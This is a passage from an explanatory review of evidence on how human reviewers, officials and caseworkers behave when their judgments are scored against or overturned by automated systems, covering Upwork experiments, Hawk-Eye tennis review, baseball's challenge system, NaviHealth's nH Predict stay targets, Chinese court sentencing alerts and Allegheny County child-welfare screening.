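The Upwork figures suggest that when workers' use of the AI was visible, they rejected more of its suggestions but were no choosier about which ones. Workers' first answers were right 55% of the time and the AI's 85%, and the two disagreed on about 47% of images. The whole 30-point gap came from those disagreements, so the AI's average advantage on them was 0.30/0.47, or about 0.63 correct answers per image. A worker who rejected suggestions at random would lose that much per rejection on average. Workers whose use of the AI was visible rejected suggestions on an extra 4.3% of images and lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, which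 is also 0.63 per rejection. Almog reached the same conclusion by simulating random rejections.

A simple model in the Upwork paper explains how a penalty for relying on the AI has this effect. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below κ, the chance that the AI is right. If she expects the evaluator to penalise switching, she should switch only when her confidence is below

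κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one switch, measured in wrong answers. The experiment provides a rough value for λ. When returning workers rated other workers' results, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, which makes λ just over a third. With κ at 0.85, a worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer she was more than about 51% sure of.

The raters earned more if the worker paired with them did well, so they had a financial reason to care only about accuracy. Some of the penalty may still have been reasonable, because if two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less probably gave better first answers.

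Some workers were reassured that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others. In a follow-up questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. Many seemed to worry about appearing unsure of themselves. When workers chose a strength for the employer to mention in public feedback, 11.9% of those whose use of the AI was private picked confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to disclose whether they had used the AI more than average.

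On Prolific, the effect came entirely from participants who weren't white. The Upwork experiment had twice as many people and found no such pattern, so the Prolific result may be a fluke.

Companies that worry about rubber-stamping often track how frequently reviewers override the AI. If reviewers know this, some may reject suggestions just to look independent. Random rejections catch some of the AI's errors but discard its correct answers at the same rate. They improve accuracy only if the reviewer's own first answers are better than the AI's, which was not true of any Upwork worker. A reviewer can therefore have a healthy override rate and still judge poorly when to override.

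### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have used an AI to score people who rate AI outputs and then measured how many of that AI's errors they caught. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether AI scoring weakens oversight. The closest studies each lack part of it. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* looked for an AI's errors, but no AI graded them. The captioners expected an AI's grade but had no errors to find. Liu and colleagues tested annotators with gold questions that an AI had helped to choose, but had no untested group for comparison.

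In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, a small study from October 2026, an AI read four reviews of one ICLR 2025 paper and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the text. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Scoring them on agreement with the AI would have penalised the harshest reviewer most, whether or not that reviewer was right. But the reviewers wrote their reviews for the conference before the AI assessed them, so the study can't show how they would have adapted to its scores.

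The missing result can't be inferred from the existing ones, because they suggest different effects. A reviewer who cares less about impressing an AI may read less carefully and miss more errors. She may also miss more if her pay depends on matching the AI's verdicts and she learns to predict them. If her manager can see how often she agrees with the AI, she may reject more of its answers, catching more errors but also overturning more correct answers. And if nobody checked her work before, any grader might make her more careful. A useful experiment would have to vary what the score rewards and who sees it, and include enough items that the AI gets wrong to measure how often reviewers catch the errors.

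## Letting an automated system overturn human calls

Sport offers the best evidence on how people judge when a machine can overrule them, because cameras record the right answer for every call, including those nobody reviews. A tennis ball lands either in or out, and an official has no private information that could justify a different call. In most other work, the right answer is missing for many of the cases that matter. For example, nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned to court, and when an AI overturns a reviewer's label, people may never learn which of them was right.

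### Line calls before and after Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye tracks tennis balls with six to ten cameras and works out where they landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. In March 2006, professional tournaments began letting players use it to challenge officials' calls. A player gets two or three challenges per set and keeps any that succeed. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's. If a player challenges, the stadium screen shows the crowd where the ball landed, and Hawk-Eye's call replaces the official's.

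*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studied 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from tournaments where players couldn't yet challenge calls. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at those tournaments, so the researchers could measure officials' accuracy in the same way with and without review. The location records don't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, they counted a mistaken "in" call. They used separate records of challenges to identify which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

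With review, officials called more of the closest balls in. The changes below are in percentage points, after adjustment for ball speed, score and type of match:

| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change with review (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Wrong "in" call | +8.6 (−0.1 to 16.3) |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Wrong "out" call | −4.1 (−11.4 to 4.0) |
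| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | Wrong "out" call | −7.7 (−13.6 to −1.3) |

The first two intervals include zero, so neither change is conclusive on its own. The evidence for a shift is that the change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the two bands inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). Officials called 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in" without review, and 49.0% with it. In signal detection terms, their threshold for calling a ball out had risen.

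Officials don't seem to have taken less care when a machine could correct them, which is one worry about automated review. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance (standard error 0.8). Between 20 and 100 mm from the line, the error rate fell by about two points, both on serves and on other shots. But on serves within 20 mm, it rose by 7.3 points from about 32%. Extra care may help with moderately difficult calls but not with a ball that lands almost on the line at 150 km/h.

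### Why officials leaned toward "in"

When Hawk-Eye exposes a mistake, a wrong "in" call is easier to correct than a wrong "out" call. After a wrong "in" call, the challenger normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must judge whether the call affected play, and either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that ruling too, so an official has good reason to dread this kind of reversal more.

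Officials shifted toward wrongly calling balls "in", even though challenges corrected 33.8% of those mistakes and only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. They therefore weren't simply trying to have as few calls reversed as possible. If fear of reversal drove the shift, they must have minded a reversed "out" call more than one and a half times as much as a reversed "in" call.

Another possible explanation is that officials learned from Hawk-Eye's replays that they were calling too many balls out. They had been calling fewer than half of the closest balls in. The change was gradual, which fits either explanation. A leading tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that officials weren't graded on Hawk-Eye's results for the first couple of years. Officials therefore seem to have changed their calls without any formal penalty for being wrong.

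*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 version of the study, which found fewer mistakes overall on close calls and attributed the shift to the psychological burden of being overruled. The November 2026 version no longer claims a clear overall improvement and leaves the officials' motives open.

Reversals also affected later calls in the same match. Officials called fewer close balls in after Hawk-Eye changed an "in" to an "out", and more in after it changed an "out" to an "in". The second response was larger by 8.9 percentage points per reversal (p = 0.032), which fits the idea that officials especially wanted to avoid stopping play by mistake. However, players choose what to challenge, and a match with many challenges may differ in other ways. When Almog and colleagues compared each response with what followed challenges that had upheld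 the official, the gap shrank to 4.9 points and could easily have been due to chance.

The main result has a similar weakness. Nearly all the matches without review were played before the matches with it, so anything else that changed in professional tennis between 2005 and 2008 could have contributed. To reduce this risk, the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, such as Miami and Cincinnati. This left 17 of the 35 tournaments, and the 14.5-point contrast fell to 10.2 points, with a p-value of 0.152. If review had no effect, a contrast at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. Leaving out any single event gave estimates between 7.7 and 12.5 points, so no one tournament produced the pattern. The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

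### When review is worth its cost

An organisation considering buying an automated reviewer usually estimates how many of its staff's current mistakes the machine would correct. This calculation assumes that people will keep making the same mistakes once the machine arrives. Almog and colleagues show how to do the calculation without that assumption.

For each kind of mistake, let E₀ be the share of calls that people get wrong without review and E₁ the share they get wrong with it, before any correction. Review corrects a fraction η of these mistakes. A mistake that stays uncorrected costs w, and putting one right costs k, since a replayed point or a second ruling takes time and may not restore what was lost. The saving per call is

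E₀w − E₁[(1 − η)w + ηk]

Added up over both kinds of mistake, this is the most that the organisation should pay for each call under review. The usual calculation puts E₀ in both places. The tennis data give these figures per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line:

| | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Mistakes with review, before correction | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
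| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If both types of mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the usual calculation, which leaves out how officials respond to the system, predicts a reduction of 3.7 mistakes per 100 calls. The actual reduction was 4.9, because the officials themselves made fewer mistakes. At the time, Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week, or about $80 for each close call. To pay for itself, the system would have to prevent mistakes that each do at least $2,174 of harm by the usual calculation, or $1,645 once the officials' response is included.

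The comparison reverses if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, because officials made more wrong "in" calls. Suppose an organisation puts the harm at $4,000 for a wrong "in" call and $400 for a wrong "out" call. It would buy the system based on the usual calculation, but not based on the fuller one.

These dollar figures use raw counts, in which mistakes before correction fell by 1.4 per 100 calls. The adjusted drop is the 1.1 points mentioned earlier, which may be due to chance, so the figures are best read as an illustration. But the method would suit any pipeline in which one type of error matters much more than the other. If an AI reviewer led content moderators to pass more borderline posts, a forecast based on their old mistakes would overstate the reviewer's value, and only a trial could measure by how much.

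### Baseball umpires redraw the strike zone

In 2026, Major League Baseball adopted a challenge system of its own. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above the plate, and a ball if it missed. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call at once, and a camera system then decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

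Lee and colleagues analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges from 2026, of which 53.6% succeeded. For pitches close to each edge of the zone, they modelled the chance of a strike call as

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how far inside the edge the pitch passed, in inches. The umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike at a distance α outside the edge, so α locates the boundary the umpire actually enforces. σ is smaller when calls switch more sharply from ball to strike. α and σ roughly correspond to threshold and sensitivity.

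Umpires' calls had been changing for years, so the researchers fitted a straight-line trend to the seasons from 2015 to 2025 and checked whether 2026 departed from it. The bottom and side edges of the enforced zone had moved inward, toward the automated zone, by more than the trend predicted, but the top edge had not. The sharpness of every edge was close to the trend, which means umpires had not become noticeably better, beyond their usual yearly progress, at telling which side of the line a pitch was on.

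The effect on mistakes depended on the pitch. These figures cover pitches within three inches of the edge and compare the 2015–2025 average with 2026:

| Type of pitch | Called a strike when outside the zone | Called a ball when inside the zone | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% → 25.0% | 15.3% → 15.4% | 27.1% → 19.9% |
| Curveball | 43.5% → 29.2% | 14.3% → 15.5% | 26.1% → 21.9% |
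| Changeup | 40.8% → 20.2% | 13.3% → 18.1% | 26.9% → 19.2% |

The changeup, a slow pitch meant to look like a fastball, shows the trade-off most clearly. Wrongly called strikes halved, while wrongly called balls rose by more than a third. A league that tracked only total mistakes would see a large improvement, even though a pitcher who relies on placing changeups just inside the zone would lose strikes more often than before. Of the six pitch types in the study, only the changeup had a rise in wrongly called balls that clearly departed from the earlier trend.

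Review may also have made calls fairer. In earlier seasons, umpires generally called a smaller strike zone for batters who had been picked for several All-Star Games, which helped those batters. In 2026 the gaps between star and ordinary batters narrowed. But umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls.

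### A new rulebook and a new report card

These changes are hard to attribute to the challenge system because the official strike zone changed in the same season. The new automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The old rulebook zone was a three-dimensional space that depended on the batter's stance. Lee and colleagues judged calls from every season against the 2026 zone, so some of the earlier "mistakes" were calls the umpires had no reason to think were wrong. The statistical model adjusts for differences between the zones. But every umpire got the new zone and the challenge system together, so no comparison group can separate their effects.

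A year earlier, the league had also shrunk the buffer it used around the edge of the zone when grading umpires, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. In 2025, umpires reached a record accuracy of 92.8% by calling more balls, but their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points, the largest of four yearly falls in a row. FanGraphs points out that 68% of calls are on pitches outside the zone, so an umpire who wants a better overall score is safest calling more balls.

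A straight line fitted to 11 seasons can't fully reflect a jump in the last one. If the 2025 grading change had a lasting effect, some of it would appear in 2026 as a departure from the trend, and Lee and colleagues would have attributed it to the new season. The grading change is also relevant to anyone who scores overseers, because umpires seem to have responded to a stricter accuracy score by moving their threshold toward the more common answer, a year before players could challenge their calls in regular-season games.

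Individual reversals give cleaner evidence about review itself, since they happen at different times to different umpires. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls after a reversal with their calls after a challenge that upheld them. When the cameras changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary moved outward for the rest of that game (p = 0.014). When they changed a strike to a ball, it moved inward, but less clearly (p = 0.145). Calls hardly changed at edges other than the one where the reversal occurred.

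Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game. The estimates were close to zero but imprecise, so a small lasting effect is possible. Umpires' calls also did not become consistently sharper after a reversal. Occasional public correction apparently leads people to compensate for a while without getting better at judging close calls.

### The mistakes nobody challenges

Cameras can correct only the calls that players challenge. When a strike call was wrong by one to three inches and the batting side still had a challenge, batters contested it about 19% to 30% of the time. The fielding side contested 31% to 65% of ball calls that were wrong by the same distance. Players can't see a pitch's exact location, and Lee and colleagues found that their challenges followed the information available to them more closely than the pitch's actual location.

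Players were more likely to challenge a wrongly called ball than a wrongly called strike, yet umpires moved toward calling balls. As in tennis, they shifted toward the mistake that was more likely to be exposed, which is hard to explain if they were simply trying to avoid being caught. In baseball, the new strike zone and the new grading could explain the shift.

Pressure from challenges may matter more within a game, when it comes from only one team. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, as showing that uneven pressure can shift umpires' thresholds during games. This could happen when the batting team has used up its challenges but the fielding team has not. A wrongly called ball can then be reversed but not a wrongly called strike, so an umpire who disliked reversals would lean toward calling strikes.

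The share of overturned calls is also a poor measure of anybody's performance, because players choose to challenge calls that look wrong. They overturned more than half of the calls they challenged in 2026, although umpires had been right on 92.8% of all calls the year before.

It can mislead about the challengers as well. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, worked out when a team should use a challenge. Let q be the chance that it succeeds, G the runs the team can expect to gain if it does, and L the expected cost of having one challenge fewer later on. The team should challenge when

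qG > (1 − q)L

which is the same as q being greater than L/(G + L). In one game, the batter Starling Marte took a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Overturning it would have been worth 0.782 runs. In another, Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with the bases empty, for a gain of 0.032 runs. If losing a challenge cost 0.1 runs in each case, Marte should have challenged with any chance of success above 11%, while Lowe would have needed to be 76% sure.

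The researchers used data from the first part of the 2026 season to build a policy on this rule, allowing for players' imperfect view of the pitch, and tested it on 983 later games. By their model, the policy would have recovered 0.536 runs per game, compared with 0.452 for the players' own decisions. It would have challenged more often, with a lower success rate. The same logic applies to annotators who can appeal against an AI's verdict. A high success rate may mean they appeal only when they are certain, and a manager who penalises failed appeals will leave more of the AI's serious mistakes in place.

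### Umpires who lost the machine's help

Under a challenge system, umpires still judge every pitch. Some of baseball's minor leagues went further and let a camera system make the calls. The umpire heard each call through an earpiece and announced it, overruling it only if it was obviously wrong. Some of these umpires later moved to leagues without the system, and Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, used their moves to study how the system had affected their skill.

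Cho compared them with umpires who had never had the system, in more than 62,000 games from 2017 to 2023. While they had it, the umpires' calls were 6.4 percentage points more accurate. After they lost it, their accuracy was 2.0 points below where it had been before they ever used it, and 3.7 points below on pitches near the edge. A drop of 2.0 points is roughly the distance between a typical umpire and one in the bottom 5%. Their skill recovered slowly:

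| Home-plate games since losing the automated calls | Accuracy compared with before the help |
|---|---|
| First game | −3.6 points |
| First five games | −2.9 points |
| Games 16 to 20 | −1.7 points |
| Game 21 onward | −1.0 points |

An umpire works behind the plate about 28 times a season, so recovery took most of a season and was still incomplete at the end.

Lack of practice explains only part of this. The minor leagues cancelled their 2020 season because of COVID-19, while the major league played a shortened one. In their first month back, minor-league umpires had lost about 0.8 points relative to major-league umpires, a marginally significant drop. A season of announcing a machine's calls therefore seems to have hurt umpires' performance more than a season at home. Cho suggests that umpires with access to better technology have less incentive to keep up their skills.

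Longer exposure to the system also reduced umpires' accuracy more. In 2023, the top minor leagues used automated calls only from Tuesday to Thursday, and the umpires' rotation made it nearly random which umpires worked those games. Umpires were 0.3 points less accurate in their next game without the system after working one game with it, and 1.2 points less accurate after working two in a row. The estimate after three games was 1.0 points, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

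Accuracy seemed to fall most among the best umpires. It fell by 4.7 points for those who were in the top quarter for accuracy before they got the help, and by 0.9 points for those in the bottom quarter, a drop that wasn't statistically clear. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean.

A change in threshold also accounts for part of the overall drop. After losing the help, umpires wrongly called strikes more often (by 2.5 points) and wrongly called balls slightly less often (by 0.5). They may have kept calling the automated zone, which was wider and shorter than the official one for much of the period. That wouldn't explain why they also did worse at first base, where they judge whether a runner is safe. Teams asked for 0.1 more video reviews per game of calls at first base, a 44% increase, and the whole increase came from calls that the review overturned.

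This is stronger evidence of lost skill than the Polish colonoscopy study provides, because Cho had a comparison group and could check each call against a measured location. But in stadiums without the best cameras, league staff plotted the pitches by hand, and the umpire's call may have influenced their plotting. Using only hand-plotted locations for every stadium reduced the estimated loss to 1.5 points.

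### When there is no measured truth

The sports results apply best to a system that is nearly always right when it overturns a human call. A tennis official who adjusts after a reversal is responding to reliable corrections, but a reviewer overturned by an AI may not be. Suppose the reviewer labels 90% of items correctly, the AI labels 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 140 of every 1,000 items, and the reviewer will be right on 45 of those. Nearly a third of the reversals would replace a correct label with a wrong one, even though the AI is more accurate overall. If the AI were right only 85% of the time, most of its reversals would be wrong.

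A reviewer who compensated after each reversal, as the officials did, would then take on some of the AI's mistakes. But she might respond differently. Almog and colleagues note that workers can reasonably contest a less reliable system or blame it for a reversal, so they may dismiss corrections that a tennis official would have to accept. The officials' reversals were also public, whereas an annotator may be the only person who sees hers. The pool of tennis officials stayed stable, but annotators who dislike being overruled can leave, which would also change who does the work.

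People's response to unequal consequences should carry over more readily. People make many borderline judgments in which either answer is defensible, and they can shift these without noticing or without anyone being able to object. If an AI rechecks only the posts that a moderator removes, the moderator can avoid being overturned by removing fewer. The incentive is stronger if the moderator must also write an explanation for an overturned removal but not for an overturned approval. The tennis evidence suggests that this shift could happen even when nobody's pay or career depends on the result, and that total accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

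In tennis, the researchers could see the shift because Hawk-Eye had measured the calls that nobody challenged. A moderation team has only a record of the decisions the AI overturned, and that record depends on both the moderators' mistakes and the AI's.

The loss of skill may extend beyond sport. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran randomised experiments in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which are skills people need to check code written by AI. On average, they weren't significantly faster either. The umpires got much of their skill back within a season, but a reviewer who has worked with AI from her first day may never have acquired the skills she needs.

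## Attaching penalties to disagreement with an algorithm

Tennis officials changed their calls even though a reversal carried no formal penalty. In some other jobs, people who depart from an algorithm face definite penalties, such as missing a performance target or having to explain themselves to a superior. Even if a human still makes the final decision, as organisations that work this way usually reply, that person may not be able to disagree freely.

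### A target for nursing-home stays

The best-documented case comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more when members spend fewer days in nursing homes. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages nursing-home care for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days each patient will stay by comparing details such as diagnosis, age and physical function with those of 6 million earlier patients.

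In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described how NaviHealth's case managers worked with these estimates. A case manager gathers the medical records, runs nH Predict and recommends either more care or an end to payment. One of the company's physicians then decides. According to internal documents, NaviHealth set a goal for 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected, and narrowed it to 1% for 2023. The goal applied to the total across patients, so if the software projected a combined 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 goal allowed them no more than 101 days in total.

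Parts of this story rest on documents, parts on former employees' accounts, and the company disputes what they add up to:

| Claim | Basis | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case managers had a 3% target, then a 1% target | Internal documents | It was one of several measures, and came from company-wide data |
| Missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal | Former employees | Nobody was judged on this measure in isolation |
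| The software in effect decided when payment stopped | Inference from the targets and from patients' cases | Physicians decide, using Medicare's criteria |

A 1% target leaves an individual case manager very little room for longer stays. One case manager had 27 patients at the time of the reporting, and nH Predict predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If that were typical, she would oversee about 810 patient-days a month, and the target would allow her eight extra. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days, but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. That extension would use up two months of her allowance unless other patients left early.

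She could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose that nH Predict is right on average, and that the stay each patient needs differs from its estimate with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who gave every patient the right stay would still exceed the target in about 44% of months and 30% of years. The documents listed the 1% goal among a single case manager's performance goals, but a goal based on company-wide data could make sense for the whole company, where such luck averages out.

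The 2023 goal also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. A patient who got worse and left early would therefore have allowed another patient to stay longer without the goal being missed.

Former employees said that supervisors questioned people who went past the projected date, and suggested retraining for those who did so repeatedly. NaviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in spring 2023. She said the reasons were late paperwork and missed performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, so her dismissal doesn't show that she would have been fired for missing the target alone. But the company said that supervisors would look more closely at case managers who missed the target, which gives them a reason to meet it.

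Patients' appeals could have balanced this pressure, because a successful appeal is a sign that payment stopped too early. Lynch said that her supervisor tracked her patients' appeals but treated a high number as a failure to prepare patients for discharge. If so, a case manager risked criticism both for extending a stay and for having a patient contest a denial, so the safest course was to persuade the patient to leave on time.

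The physicians' final say protects patients only if they look at the evidence afresh. In 2021, case managers complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of the complaint and that it trains physicians to read every document. Even a careful physician starts from a file and a recommendation prepared by someone with a length-of-stay target.

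### Whether patients were worse off

Some denials that followed the software's estimate were wrong. In 2019, nH Predict estimated a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, and a federal judge later called its decision "at best, speculative". In 2020, another judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay for Dolores Millam's full stay, which it had stopped covering within days of her projected discharge date. Both cases came before the 2022 and 2023 targets, so they aren't evidence of the targets' effects.

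The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the figure comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and counts only denials that patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People who contest a decision tend to be the ones with a good case.

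Denials became more common. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority's staff, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These requests were for approval in advance, whereas the case managers' target covered patients already admitted. The report does not establish whether software or people caused the increase. Humana, another insurer, refused a growing share of requests for long-term acute care hospitals after training sessions that stressed to reviewers how much those hospitals cost. Managers can evidently make reviewers stricter without an algorithm.

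Broad comparisons of patients' health don't show harm. According to *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, hospital readmissions were 1.5 percentage points lower in Medicare Advantage, from a base of 24.5%, and deaths were 0.3 points lower. Nursing-home patients in the private plans were also more likely to regain everyday abilities within 30 days. But the study covers the whole private programme, so its averages could easily miss harm to the minority of patients who needed care for much longer than the software projected, for whom a case manager's judgment matters most.

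A better test, which nobody has published, would follow the same case managers as the target tightened and check whether the patients they stopped recommending for longer stays went back to hospital more often.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians. A judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. These claims depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

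The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors, back to November 2017. UnitedHealth had called the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise," and the court left that question for later in the case. The records could show whether staff were penalized for missing the target. So far, the only evidence that they were comes from former employees' accounts.

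UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion for certification is due on 31 December 2026 and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

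KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reported that, since January 2024, federal rules have required insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, and that a suitably qualified professional must review a denial. UnitedHealthcare said its practices were already consistent with the rules. The rules govern the grounds for a decision, but a staff target influences which patients employees argue for before that decision is made.

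### Chinese judges who must explain a deviation

In Chinese courts, judges who disagree with the software must explain why. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* draws on fieldwork and documents to describe how the software fits into a judge's work.

Before ruling, the judge must search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. The judge then drafts a judgment, and the system compares it with earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. If the draft diverges, the system issues a warning, and some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft must justify the deviation to the court's leadership before going ahead.

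Judges can still make unusual rulings under the system, but these take more work than usual rulings and draw a superior's attention. A judge who wrongly follows the earlier cases gets no warning and doesn't have to explain the ruling. Having to justify a decision can make people think harder, but here judges know in advance which ruling they won't have to justify.

Luo concludes that the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and that some judges start with the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. In one court in Jiangsu province, where software drafts whole judgments, judges spoke of "multiple-choice justice". A provincial high court described a shift from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". These accounts from inside the system make conformity plausible, but Luo gives no figures on how often judges changed a draft after an alert, or on whether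 the changed rulings were worse.

The courts have a legitimate reason to want conformity, since two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get similar sentences. A warning can flag a sentence that departs from the norm because the judge was hasty or prejudiced. Luo also sees a political motive, because the Communist Party has long regarded judicial discretion as a risk.

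More consistent rulings aren't necessarily more accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that earlier cases point to the right outcome in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that judges depart from them 100 times, 60 times rightly and 40 times wrongly. With alerts, they depart only 30 times, 25 of them rightly:

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings in line with earlier cases | 90% | 97% |
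| Wrong departures | 40 | 5 |
| Cases that needed a departure and didn't get one | 40 | 75 |
| Total wrong outcomes | 80 | 80 |

The courts would become much more consistent but would make as many mistakes as before. The mistakes would affect different people, mainly those with unusual cases.

The available figures measure agreement too. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin studied Shanghai's "206" system, which recommends sentences to prosecutors from more than 50 variables. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it, and the assisted cases took 23% less time. Wu and Lin report that the system seems to make sentencing more consistent and to reduce arbitrary detention. But the system also assists judges, and a judge and prosecutor who consult the same software will agree more often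 whether or not its recommendation is right, just as annotators did when they all saw the same suggested labels. Prosecutors may also have used it more in straightforward cases.

Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that prosecutors find it hard to move away from a recommended sentence once they have seen it. Wu and Lin also describe how a prosecutor or judge who followed the software can avoid blame by pointing to it if the sentence turns out to be wrong.

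China's top court rejects that excuse. In March 2026, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, said that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. This makes judges answerable for bad rulings, but departing from the algorithm still takes extra work. It could even make judges more cautious about departing from it. A judge who alone bears responsibility, and has already had to defend a deviation in writing or in person, may feel more exposed if the ruling goes wrong than one who ruled in line with the algorithm.

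### Call screeners in Allegheny County

People can disagree with an algorithm often even when disagreement is penalized. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records on the family.

For some scores, the tool also sets a default decision. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the highest-risk reports default to an investigation, while reports that score 12 or less default to no investigation if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they "do so regularly".

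Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed these workers and watched them handle reports. They found that how far workers relied on the tool depended partly on organisational pressures around it, what they knew about a family beyond the tool's data, and their sense of where its predictions differed from their own aims. These accounts show that workers felt pressure, but they don't establish that the county punished anyone for overriding the tool too much, or that the pressure changed particular decisions.

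For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, and researchers later worked out the correct ones. This let them test whether workers could still catch the tool's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They couldn't see the correct score, so they must have noticed that the displayed one didn't fit the call or the family's records. The county had strongly encouraged investigations for the highest scores, but workers evidently still used their judgment. Some may have been deterred from overriding, but this can't be checked because there was no comparison group of workers who could override freely.

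GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker using that judgment to discount a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the current report. Over the four years of decisions in the study, the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children was 9%, compared with 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. If pressure had led workers to override the algorithm less often, the gap would probably have been wider.

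A narrower gap doesn't prove that the overrides protected children better, because some reports that workers screened out may have involved real danger, and the county learns less about families it doesn't investigate. The evidence from Allegheny supports letting workers override the algorithm, but it doesn't show that following the algorithm made children less safe.

### A recommendation as cover for judges

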